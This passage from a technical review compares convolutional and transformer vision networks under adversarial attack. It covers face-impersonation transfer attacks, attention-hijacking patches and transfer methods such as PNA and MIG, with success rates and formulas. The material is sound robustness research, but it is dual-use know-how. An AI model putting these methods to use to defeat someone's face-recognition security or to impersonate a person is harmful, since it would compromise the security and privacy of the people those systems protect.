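*Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attack on five convolutional face networks and Swin-S, a small Swin transformer. The attacker has full access to one network and has the target's embedding from that network. The attack starts from 100 random faces and adjusts the input of an image generator until each face's embedding is close to the target's. It averages the generator inputs over the later steps to make the result less specific to one network. It then uses another network to choose the most promising face. Jung and colleagues compared that face with a different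 photograph of the target, so reproducing one particular image was not enough.

The table shows percentage success rates on AgeDB, a collection of photographs of people at different ages. Each transfer rate is an average over the other five networks.

| Network | White-box | Transfer from this network | Transfer to this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 89.7 | 56.1 | 87.9 |
| MobFace | 93.7 | 86.3 | 59.3 |
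| ResNet50 | 91.6 | 76.5 | 85.7 |
| ResNet100 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 73.0 |
| Swin-S | 96.3 | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| VGGNet | 89.3 | 61.6 | 88.2 |

The white-box rates are close to the rates at which the networks accept a real photograph of the target, 91.7 to 97.2 per cent. The attack therefore had little room to do better on any of the networks, so these rates do not show which one is most resistant.

Swin-S, a transformer, was harder than average to fool with transferred attacks, but MobFace, a light convolutional network, was harder still. Swin-S was also one of the best surrogates. In this experiment, the difference between attention and convolution did not prevent attacks from transferring. The two highest transfer rates on AgeDB were between Swin-S and ResNet100, a convolutional network, at 95.7 per cent with Swin-S as the surrogate and 94.9 per cent in the other direction.

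The six networks seem to form two groups. Adversarial faces computed on FaceNet, ResNet50 or VGGNet fooled MobFace, ResNet100 and Swin-S only 51 per cent of the time on average. In the opposite direction, every success rate was at least 84 per cent. Training data could explain this difference, since Jung and colleagues used networks trained on either CASIA-WebFace or the larger MS-1M. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of training data from the effects of backbone and loss function.

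The method used Swin-T, a smaller version of Swin-S, to choose the final face, which could have favoured transfer to Swin-S. QEZOGE, an older method in the comparison, did not use this selection step, but it also succeeded less often on Swin-S than on ResNet100 and more often on Swin-S than on MobFace. Using Swin-T therefore probably did not cause this ranking, although it may have raised the success rate on Swin-S.

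### Lower transfer to a ViT

Two further studies attacked a plain ViT trained for face verification, with an addition that uses the positions of facial landmarks. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) generated faces that matched a target but differed from it in a chosen attribute, such as sex. An attack counted as successful only if the network accepted the match and a separate classifier found the chosen attribute in the face.

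The method relies on the geometry of the embedding space. Faces with the chosen attribute span a set of k directions in a space of d dimensions. The attack finds the point in that set closest to the target's embedding and uses a generator to turn it into a face. For a random target, the average similarity between the embedding and its closest point is approximately

cos θ ≈ √(k / d)

With 100 directions and 512 dimensions, this gives 0.44. The ViT's threshold on LFW was lower, at 0.23, which leaves room for errors in generating the face. The formula doesn't depend on the backbone, so it applies equally to a convolutional network and a transformer with embeddings of the same length.

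The backbone could still affect transfer, because two networks may arrange faces differently. Kim and colleagues generated attack faces using a ResNet-100 and tested them on the ViT and on a convolutional network, Inception ResNet-101. The two tested networks had almost the same threshold. With one of the two face generators, an average of 81 per cent of attacks on LFW across five attributes succeeded on the ViT, compared with 92 per cent on the convolutional network. On FairFace, a more ethnically balanced collection, the rates were 53 and 76 per cent.

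This is the clearest case of an impersonation attack transferring less well to a transformer face recognition network, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture. The surrogate and the convolutional victim were both trained with the ArcFace loss, while the ViT was trained with AdaFace, and each of the three networks was trained on a different dataset.

The ViT also failed to resist the attack once the attacker had information about its embeddings. When the attack could use the ViT's similarity scores between the target and 100 other faces, its average success rate on FairFace rose from 53 to 93 per cent, compared with a white-box rate of 92 per cent on the ResNet-100. Most transfer failures therefore came from a mismatch between the two embedding spaces rather than from difficulty in finding a face that the ViT would accept.

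### A stricter threshold

In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) set each threshold so that only one stranger in a million would pass. This raised the ViT's threshold to 0.52, above the 0.44 average the formula gives for randomly placed directions. They improved the attack by choosing the 100 directions along which faces vary most, correcting for differences between the surrogate and victim, and training a more accurate face generator. The attacker again received 100 similarity scores. The surrogate was a ResNet-100 trained with ArcFace on Glint360K.

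On LFW, the attack succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time on the ViT, 84.9 and 89.3 per cent on two other ResNet-100s, and 76.8 per cent on the surrogate. The threshold cannot explain the ViT's low rate, because the ViT had the lowest threshold of the four models. Kim and colleagues attribute the low rate to the ViT's differences from the surrogate in architecture, loss and training data. The ViT's exact rate is less certain than its ranking, because an earlier passage of the study gives 20 per cent for what appears to be the same test.

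They also tested possible defences by using the same surrogate to attack two more ResNet-100s that had been trained differently. The success rate fell to 41.3 per cent on the one trained to spread embeddings more evenly over the sphere, and to 0.13 per cent on the one trained to remain accurate at a stricter threshold. Success on a single convolutional backbone thus ranged from 0.13 to 89.3 per cent depending on training, and the ViT's 32.6 per cent is well within that range. The ViT's resistance could therefore come entirely from how it was trained rather than from attention.

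Many of the generated faces also looked unlike their targets to a human observer. The attack therefore exploited the embedding space and did not merely recover the target's appearance. Kim and colleagues did not measure resemblance separately for each victim model, so it is unknown whether a face must look more like the target to fool the ViT.

### Untested networks

Most impersonation attacks on face verification are still tested only on convolutional networks. *DiffAttack* (2026), which edits faces with an image generator, highlights its transfer to IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, three of the four networks that Ahmadieh and Karimian attacked. Dutta and Zhang targeted Swin transformers with patches, but these networks were closed-set classifiers of ten people.

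Privacy cloaks are dodging attacks that alter people's photographs to stop face recognition from identifying them, and their tests leave a similar gap. The victim networks whose backbones *AdvCloak* (2023) names are MobileNet, SENet and an Inception-ResNet, all convolutional. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) reports that its masks prevented identification more than 90 per cent of the time on unfamiliar networks. Those networks were ResNets with 18 to 100 layers, so the result covers changes in depth and training data but not a change from convolutional to attention-based networks.

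Suitable networks for a controlled test already exist. *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026), a study of low-resolution face recognition, compared ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Swin-Base networks trained on the same four million photographs (WebFace4M) with the same choice of three losses. With the CosFace loss, they ranked the right person first in 72.7, 73.6 and 72.7 per cent of searches, respectively, on TinyFace, a collection of small, poor-quality images. Testing an impersonation attack on these three networks, at thresholds with equal false accept rates, would remove the differences in data and loss that affect the comparisons above. The test would still have to account for size, because ViT-Base and Swin-Base are much larger than ResNet-50.

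## Direct attacks on convolutional and transformer image classifiers trained alike

The face experiments could not separate the effects of a network's architecture from those of its training. Experiments on ordinary image classification offer more control, because researchers can train both kinds of network on ImageNet and attack them in the same way. These networks do not recognise faces, and most of the attacks were untargeted, so the results are only indirect evidence about impersonation.

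Most of these studies report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attacks are white-box unless stated otherwise.

### Differences between off-the-shelf networks

A ViT and a ResNet downloaded from a public collection differ in much more than attention. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons had set ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, against ViT-B, with about 86 million. The networks had also been trained on different datasets, for different lengths of time and with different augmentation, which alters training images to make them harder. Transformer training often combines RandAugment, which distorts an image at random; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

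Many later comparisons use DeiT, a ViT whose training recipe lets it learn from ImageNet alone. Its small version, DeiT-S, has about 22 million parameters, which is close enough to ResNet-50 to make the two natural to compare.

Minor training choices can change the outcome of an attack. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. An untargeted patch fooled the network 51.3 per cent of the time when it used weight standardisation, which rescales the filters. Adding group normalisation, which rescales the features, raised the rate to 71.1 per cent, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 94 per cent. BiT, a ResNet variant often compared with ViT, uses both techniques, while ViT uses neither.

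### Whole-image attacks before and after matching

Tests on public versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a transformer, suggest that transformers are far more robust. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, with changes limited to about a quarter of one pixel level. Under attack, ResNet-50 still classified 25.4 per cent of images correctly, and DeiT-S 51.9 per cent.

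Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S themselves, each for 100 epochs on ImageNet alone, and the two networks reached almost equal accuracy on unaltered images (76.9 and 76.8 per cent). Under AutoAttack at the same budget, accuracy fell to 17.8 per cent for ResNet-50 and 22.1 per cent for DeiT-S. The transformer led by 4 points, compared with 26 between the public versions. The two studies used different test images, but that is unlikely to explain much of the change. The usual DeiT recipe runs for 300 epochs, so the public DeiT-S had probably trained three times as long.

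At a perturbation budget of 4 levels, the attack reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, so Bai and colleagues used adversarial training to compare them at that budget. The ResNet did worse at first, but one change to it closed the gap.

| Network | Activation function | Accuracy without attack (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 35.5 |
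| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 35.5 |

An activation function transforms each feature between layers. ReLU, the usual choice in ResNets, replaces negative values with zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is smooth. Adversarial training depends on gradients with respect to the image, and Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to GELU's smoothness. The 9-point difference in the first and third rows therefore came from a component that either family can use.

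The two networks in this comparison were trained with different recipes. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and was unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. Training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe lowered its robust accuracy by 8.4 points under a different attack. "Trained alike" can therefore mean that both networks used the same recipe, which can handicap one of them, or that each used a recipe that suited it, which leaves some differences in training.

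Augmentation explained another apparent advantage of transformers. Bai and colleagues ran an untargeted black-box attack, which does not use the attacked model's gradients. It pastes up to four textured patches from a ready-made collection over at most 10 per cent of the image. Robust accuracy was 19.7 per cent for ResNet-50 and 47.7 per cent for DeiT-S. Retraining ResNet-50 with the transformer's three augmentations raised its robust accuracy to 48.6 per cent. Using CutMix alone raised it to 49.1 per cent, probably because CutMix trains a network on images that contain rectangles from other images.

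### Newer convolutional networks

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) compared each family at its best instead of matching training recipes, arguing that forcing the training to be similar can damage one of the families. All their networks were pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The important change was that, besides the older BiT networks, they included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no attention.

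The tests used natural images, not adversarial attacks. On ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the best BiT network scored 30.8 per cent, the largest Swin 59.5 per cent and the largest ConvNeXt 61.1 per cent. Different preprocessing raised the smallest BiT network's score on the same photographs from 11.0 to 26.9 per cent.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether attention leads a network to use more of the evidence in an image. They joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph, so that either half was enough to find the right answer. Convolutional and transformer networks both relied almost entirely on the digit. Replacing it with a random one reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, while replacing the photograph had almost no effect on most networks.

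Whether transformers cope better with natural changes remains disputed. Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S still beat the ResNet on ImageNet-A, by 12.2 per cent to 6.3, after they had tuned the ResNet's training. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) argues that convolutional networks with a few design elements borrowed from transformers can outperform them on such images. Neither result predicts the outcome of an adversarial attack, as the experiments with patches show especially clearly.

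### How one patch can capture attention

For single patches, the attention formula given earlier has three steps. Patch i has a query qᵢ, patch j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, s is a score and a is a weight:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A standard ViT has 196 patches and one extra vector, the class token, which collects the information for the final classification. If all the scores are equal, each of the 197 tokens has a weight of about 0.5 per cent. An attack on one patch can change that patch's key. If this raises its score with every query by 5, its weight becomes

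e⁵ / (e⁵ + 196) ≈ 0.43

A rise of 10 makes the weight 0.99, so the attention output at every position consists almost entirely of one value, which the attacker also controls.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained networks can have all their queries in one cluster and all their keys in another, some distance away. One key can then score highly with all the queries at once, because moving it towards their cluster increases its score with nearly all of them. If keys and queries were intermingled, the same move would bring the key closer to some queries and farther from others.

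The weights that produce queries and keys can also amplify a small change if they are large. A standard measure of this amplification was 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained ViT-B. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, so the weakness comes partly from what the network learns and not just from the attention formula.

Ordinary gradient attacks tend to overlook this weakness. A perturbation can act through the values or through the attention weights, but in the trained transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the weights was typically about one-twentieth of the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a term that directly increases the average score between the attacked key, p, and the n queries:

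(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢₚ

The attack combines this term across all layers, giving most influence to those where it has the greatest effect.

The clearest evidence that a single token can make an attack succeed comes from DETR, an object detector with a convolutional backbone followed by a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues used a targeted attack that aimed to make DETR report only background, rather than a different object. A patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image reduced one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, despite the convolutional backbone. When they replaced the attacked token, one of at least 625, with the same token from the unaltered image, the score recovered to 48.9.

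### Patches on networks with the same training recipe

Gu and colleagues provide the best-matched comparison of patch attacks. They paired ResNet-50 with DeiT-S and ResNet-18 with DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, and trained both ResNets with exactly the DeiT recipe. The networks in each pair had similar sizes and accuracy. The attack could change every pixel by any amount within one or more squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square coincided with one of the transformer's patches and covered 0.5 per cent of the image. The table gives success rates in per cent on images that both networks in a pair classified correctly.

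| Network | One square, untargeted | Two squares, untargeted | One square, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| DeiT-S | 61.5 | 95.4 | 24.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 15.4 |
| DeiT-Ti | 63.3 | 95.8 | 32.3 |

The targeted column is unusually useful because it compares similarly trained networks under attacks that aim for a specific wrong class. Gu and colleagues picked that class at random for each image, so the averages do not depend on one easy or difficult target. DeiT-S was twice as easy to fool as ResNet-50 in the untargeted attack and more than three times as easy in the targeted one. The main limitation is that the column covers only two pairs of trained networks.

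The transformers were also more vulnerable when the change was faint. When each pixel could change by no more than about 8 levels, an untargeted attack on one square succeeded 11.2 per cent of the time on DeiT-Ti and 2.9 per cent on ResNet-18.

Natural damage, by contrast, affected the convolutional network more than the transformer. When Gu and colleagues corrupted 160 of the 196 patches with noise, blur and similar defects, ResNet-50 misclassified 43.4 per cent of the images and DeiT-S misclassified 22.1 per cent. Visualisations of attention suggested that the transformer gave little weight to damaged patches but a lot to adversarial ones.

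This helps reconcile Gu and colleagues' results with those of Bai and colleagues, who found no disadvantage for transformers against patches. Bai and colleagues took their textures from a fixed collection, and much of the textures' effect may have come from covering part of the object. Gu and colleagues computed each patch pixel from the network's gradients, so their patches could manipulate attention. Their ResNets were also trained with the DeiT augmentation, so a difference in augmentation cannot account for the gap.

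Results from two other networks suggest that global attention is the cause. Mixer cuts images into patches as ViT does but has no attention, and the single-square attack fooled it 31.4 per cent of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that its windows prevent one patch from influencing the whole image at once.

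They also tested the explanation by smoothing attention. Dividing every score by a number greater than one before computing the weights makes it harder for one patch to dominate. In the example above, dividing by 2 reduces the rise from 10 to 5 and the weight from 99 to 43 per cent. Smoothing made DeiT more robust with little loss of accuracy, but hardly changed Swin.

### The patch grid

The squares in the table lined up exactly with the transformer's grid, which could give an attacker an advantage that a real patch would not have. Gu and colleagues tested this in two ways and got very different results.

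The first test measured how well a finished patch worked after it was moved. On DeiT-S, its success rate was 0.3 per cent after a shift of one pixel and 8.4 per cent after a horizontal shift of 16 pixels, which placed it exactly over the next grid cell. On DeiT-Ti, the corresponding rates were 2.5 and 29.2 per cent. A misaligned patch spreads over two or more tokens that also contain original pixels, so none of them receives the pattern that the attack computed.

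*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes this sensitivity as a serious obstacle to printed patches and a difference from convolutional networks. The paper is right about the obstacle, but Gu and colleagues' figures do not support the claimed difference. Their patches for ResNet-50 succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time after every shift, including shifts of 16 and 32 pixels.

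In the second test, the attack computed a new patch for a random position chosen without regard to the grid. The untargeted success rate on DeiT-S fell from 61.5 to 47.9 per cent, but DeiT-S remained easier to fool than ResNet-50. Alignment therefore matters much more when reusing a finished patch than when making a new one for a known position.

An adversarial patch is also more effective when it fills a whole cell. When Lovisotto and colleagues reduced an untargeted patch from 16 by 16 pixels to 8 by 8, leaving three-quarters of the cell unchanged, the robust accuracy of ViT-B rose from 0.1 to 50.1 per cent.

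Convolutional networks are more sensitive than transformers to the patch's position. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, moving an untargeted patch from the corner to the centre reduced ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 49.0 to 31.1 per cent, while the transformers' accuracy changed little. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets, even on photographs with the main object in a corner. They suggest that central pixels affect more of a convolutional network's features. Using only corner patches, as Lovisotto and colleagues did in their main experiment, therefore makes the convolutional network look more robust by comparison.

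### Concentrated and scattered changes

How an attack spreads its changes can determine which of two networks is more robust. Fu and colleagues tested this with public versions of DeiT and ResNet, so the networks' training was not matched. All the attacks were untargeted. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with pixel counts rounded.

| Change allowed | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
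| 25 pixels in one square | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| 200 pixels in one square | 26.5 | 16.6 |
| 200 pixels anywhere in the image | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| One whole square, at most 8 levels per value | 51.2 | 66.8 |
| One whole square, at most 128 levels per value | 24.6 | 14.5 |

When the attack had to place all 200 changed pixels in one square, it did more harm to the transformer DeiT-S than to the convolutional ResNet-50. When it could scatter them, it did more harm to ResNet-50. Changing a few pixels in a square leaves most of its token intact, but strongly changing the whole square lets the attacker control the token. A perturbation limit for the whole image is closer to the scattered case, which helps explain why earlier studies found transformers more robust.

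Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are consistently weaker against full-strength patches. This is clear for the smaller pairs, but the largest pair was close: with an ordinary loss, DeiT-B kept 22.1 per cent accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 22.6. Adding a term that draws the model's attention to the attacked square reduced DeiT-B to 19.0 per cent. An attack that targets attention can therefore create a gap that an ordinary attack does not, and ResNets have no equivalent component to exploit.

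When Gu and colleagues attacked with faint patches of about 8 levels, DeiT-Ti was weaker than a ResNet-18 trained the same way. Fu and colleagues found the opposite order at 8 levels, with robust accuracies of 57.6 per cent for DeiT-Ti and 45.3 per cent for the public ResNet-18. Training may not fully explain the difference, because the studies also chose the square and ran the attack differently. Still, the apparent advantage of transformers against weak local changes was absent from Gu and colleagues' better-matched comparison.

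### The same architecture with different pre-training

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same basic architecture but are trained differently. ViT is normally trained on a larger dataset first, while DeiT is trained on ImageNet with heavier augmentation. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked public versions of both with a single patch in the corner of the image, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. The results below are for attacks using an ordinary loss with momentum. "384" marks versions that take images of 384 by 384 pixels, in which the patch covers 0.17 per cent of the area.

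| Network | Robust accuracy, untargeted attack (%) | Success rate, targeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 38.9 |
| ViT-T | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| DeiT-T | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| ViT-B | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| DeiT-B | 16.8 | 75.2 |
| ViT-B-384 | 13.2 | 23.8 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 41.7 | 4.7 |

ViT-B was more vulnerable than DeiT-B to the untargeted attack, but DeiT-B was much easier to push towards the chosen class. The two networks share an architecture, so this reversal must come from training or from the particular class. A ranking under untargeted attack therefore cannot substitute for one under targeted attack, even when the attack method, the patch and the networks are the same.

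In the targeted attack, ViT-B was only slightly less resistant than ResNet-50, and the two high-resolution transformers were more resistant than ResNet-50. Lovisotto and colleagues nevertheless describe targeted success as higher on the transformers. Adding their attention term changed the targeted results by at most 2.7 points in either direction. They used a single target class and warn that its properties may have biased some results. Gu and colleagues used random targets, which makes their results more reliable for comparing the two families.

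Cools and colleagues' study of four ViT-B models, mentioned earlier, also varied pre-training. The patches made the models miss a person at the following rates:

| Pre-training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Labelled images, ImageNet-21k | 40.0 |
| Labelled images, ImageNet | 66.4 |
| DINOv3, self-supervised | 65.2 |
| DINO, self-supervised | 99.97 |

The rates that Cools and colleagues report appear to measure white-box attacks. The loss for each patch uses the ViT's own probability that the image contains a person, and the results list a separate number of optimisation steps for each model, from 3,024 to 5,328. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that they made the patches on YOLOv5, a convolutional object detector, and carried them over to the transformers. The rates therefore do not support the study's conclusion that patches transferred from convolutional networks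 to transformers.

The model could output only "person" or "no person", so any attack that caused an error also produced a specific wrong answer. With more classes, untargeted and targeted attacks could give very different results.

Another problem is that the patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of the image, enough to hide much of a person, and Cools and colleagues did not test patches of random noise for comparison. DINOv3 may also have missed many people in unaltered images. One table in the paper gives its recall as 68.6 per cent, which would mean it missed 31 per cent of them, although another gives its accuracy as 94.2 per cent.

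The lower rate after pre-training on ImageNet-21k fits their suggestion that more varied data makes a model more robust. But this evidence comes from one pair of models, and the attack on the more resistant model ran for about 1,000 fewer steps. The study's results also can't show which part of the pre-training made DINO so much more vulnerable than the other three.

### Adversarial training in both families

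Written as a formula, adversarial training solves

minimise over the network's weights: average of [ maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + r, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct class and r the perturbation. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, and training repeats it as the network changes.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) applies this method to three networks of similar size. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional and shrinks its grid of features in stages. ViT-S uses attention and keeps its grid the same size throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a ViT but uses convolutions in place of attention, so the effect of attention can be tested separately from the rest of the design.

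The basic training ran for 50 epochs from random weights. The full training started from a network already trained on unaltered images, added heavy augmentation and ran for 300 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy (%) against untargeted whole-image attacks with a budget of 4 levels.

| Network | Basic training | Full training | Full training with convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
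| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Replacing attention with convolution in the ViT layout made almost no difference in the first two columns, so ConvNeXt-T's advantage over the other two networks must come from something else in its design, perhaps the gradual reduction of the grid. Better training added about 12 points to each of the three networks, more than twice the largest gap between them.

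The convolutional stem replaces the ViT's division of the image into separate squares with four small convolutional layers. Each layer halves the height and width, so the stem produces the same grid. Neighbouring tokens then share information about pixels near their borders. The stem added 4.1 points to ViT-S and narrowed its gap with ConvNeXt-T to 1.4 points.

The order of the two families changed again when attacks used a norm that was not used in training. With the stem and full training, Singh and colleagues found that ViT-S kept 50.4 per cent accuracy against perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm, while ConvNeXt-T kept 48.4 per cent. They also found that enlarging the test images improved robustness at a budget of 4 levels, without a change of architecture.

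Training a network against faint changes to the whole image only partly protects it from patches. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 at a budget of 4 levels, then attacked them with untargeted patches of unlimited strength. Against one patch, this training raised robust accuracy from 4.0 to 22.5 per cent for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7 to 23.5 per cent for ResNet-18. Against two patches, the trained networks kept only 6.3 and 11.6 per cent respectively. Against a whole-image attack of 2 levels, however, DeiT-Ti was more robust than ResNet-18, at 41.8 per cent compared with 37.2.

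## Transfer of attacks between convolutional and transformer image classifiers

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim model may use a surrogate from the other family of networks. Most measurements of how much this reduces the attack's success come from ordinary image classifiers. None of the experiments below used faces, and unless an attack is described as targeted, it only had to make the victim miss the correct class. Most of the experiments allowed each pixel value to change by up to about 16 levels out of 255, which can be visible.

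### The first transfer matrices

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared seven ImageNet classifiers: three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two BiT networks, the ResNet variant described earlier. For each surrogate i and victim j, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, attacked i, and counted how often the altered images also fooled j:

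t(i, j) = (altered images that j misclassifies) / 1,000

They ran the fast gradient sign method, an ordinary iterative attack and its momentum variant, and kept the highest of the three rates. The table shows their average ImageNet results by type of network, in per cent.

| Surrogate | ViT victims | BiT victims | ResNet victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 59 | 33 | 37 |
| BiT | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| ResNet | 24 | 40 | 88 |

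In this table, attacks transfer less well between ViTs and ResNets than within either group, and better from ViTs to ResNets than the reverse. Both patterns recur in later work. For example, perturbations computed on ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 in 44.0 per cent of cases, while those computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B in 23.8 per cent. One passage in the paper swaps the surrogate and victim models, which would reverse the second pattern, but the caption and worked examples agree with the reading used here.

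However, low transfer rates also occurred between networks of the same type. BiT and ResNet are both convolutional, yet perturbations from BiT fooled the ResNets only half as often as perturbations from ViTs did. BiT differs from an ordinary ResNet in its pre-training and in how it rescales weights and features. Transfer also depended on image size. Perturbations from ViT-L fooled ViT-B 90.9 per cent of the time when ViT-L took images of 224 by 224 pixels, but 28.0 per cent when it took images of 512 by 512. Perturbations from the 512-pixel version fooled ResNet-50 about as often, at 28.4 per cent.

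The direction of the asymmetry also varies with the dataset and the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8 levels, attacks transferred from plain ViTs to ResNets 16 per cent of the time and from ResNets to ViTs 7 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the rates were 11 and 20 per cent respectively. With BiT as the convolutional network, attacks transferred better from the transformers than to them on both datasets.

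Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*, found the same two patterns on ImageNet with the single-step fast gradient sign method, at budgets of up to a tenth of the pixel range (about 25 levels). Their surrogates and victims included ViTs, convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet-18, and hybrids of the two. They show the rates only as colour charts. They chose a single-step attack because earlier work had found that it transfers better than an iterative one, so little can be concluded from their results about stronger attacks.

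The size of the gap varies widely between studies. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), by Yu, Gu and colleagues, used the same budget as the ImageNet tests above. With an ordinary iterative attack, perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 2.3 per cent of the time, and those from ViT-B fooled ResNet-50 10.2 per cent of the time. Adding momentum raised these rates to 6.2 and 21.6 per cent, still far below the 23.8 and 44.0 per cent that Mahmood and colleagues reported for networks with the same names. The studies used different images and possibly different trained weights. Both found that ViT-B was the better surrogate, but their rates cannot be generalized to all convolutional networks and transformers.

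### Gradients that overfit the surrogate

An iterative attack can overfit its surrogate by exploiting details that other networks do not share. A transformer gives it an extra way to do so, through the attention weights. If A is the matrix of attention weights and V the matrix of patch values, the output of attention is AV, and a small change in the image alters it by

∂(AV) = A ∂V + (∂A) V

The first term acts through the values and the second through the attention weights. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, argued that the second term leads an attack to exploit relations between patches that are specific to the surrogate. Their Pay No Attention (PNA) attack sets ∂A to zero when computing the gradient, but the surrogate still classifies the image with its usual attention weights.

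To test the idea, Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B into three groups and tried all eight combinations of keeping and skipping the attention gradients. Transfer was worst when they kept the gradients in every layer and best when they skipped them in every layer. Lovisotto and colleagues, by contrast, strengthened their white-box patch attacks by adding a term that acts directly on attention. An attack that manipulates one network's attention can work well against that network but transfer poorly to another.

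A second method, PatchOut, updates 130 randomly chosen patches of the image's 196 at each step, so the perturbation on one patch cannot depend on every other patch being perturbed. Wei and colleagues also added a term that rewards a large ℓ2 norm. The table shows how each part affected the success rate (in per cent) with ViT-B as the surrogate.

| Attack | Transformer victims | Convolutional victims | Robustly trained convolutional victims |
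|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative | 27.0 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| With PatchOut | 34.9 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| With ℓ2 term | 37.8 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| With PNA | 42.5 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| With all three | 59.2 | 36.2 | 23.9 |

PNA helped most, although the paper's introduction gives the starting rate on transformers as 29.9 per cent, which would make the gain a little smaller. The ℓ2 term is not specific to transformers, yet it helped more than PatchOut. It pushes more pixels towards the limit of the perturbation budget, so part of the improvement may come from a larger and more visible change. Size alone is unlikely to explain transfer, because Yu and colleagues found little correlation between the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation and how well it transferred.

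Averaged over four transformer surrogates, the full method succeeded 58.7 per cent of the time on other transformers and 42.6 per cent on ordinary convolutional networks. The standard iterative attack succeeded 26.2 and 14.2 per cent of the time, respectively. The full method therefore raised the success rate on convolutional networks from 54 to 73 per cent of the rate on transformers, although the gap between the two rates grew from 12 to 16 percentage points. The study did not test transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, and PNA cannot help there because a convolutional surrogate has no attention gradients to skip.

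### Integrated gradients

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, proposed a method that works with surrogates from either family. Momentum Integrated Gradients, or MIG, replaces the gradient at the current image with one collected along a path from a blank image b, usually black, to the image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + ξ(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dξ

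Here f is the network's probability for a class and i is a pixel value. In practice, MIG adds up the gradients at 20 points on the path and accumulates the result over successive steps, as the momentum attack does. It then changes the pixels according to the sign of the accumulated result.

Ma and colleagues attribute the improved transfer to implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input also have identical integrated gradients. This cannot explain an advantage over ordinary gradients, which have the same property because functions that are equal everywhere have equal derivatives.

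The averaging is a more likely reason. With a black starting image, xᵢ − bᵢ is never negative, so the sign of the integrated gradient depends only on the average gradient over dimmed copies of the image. A direction that helps on only one version of the image tends to cancel out, much as it does in attacks that randomly resize the image at each step. The averaging also takes more computation. With 25 steps and 20 points per step, MIG computes 500 gradients per image, compared with 25 for an ordinary attack with the same number of steps.

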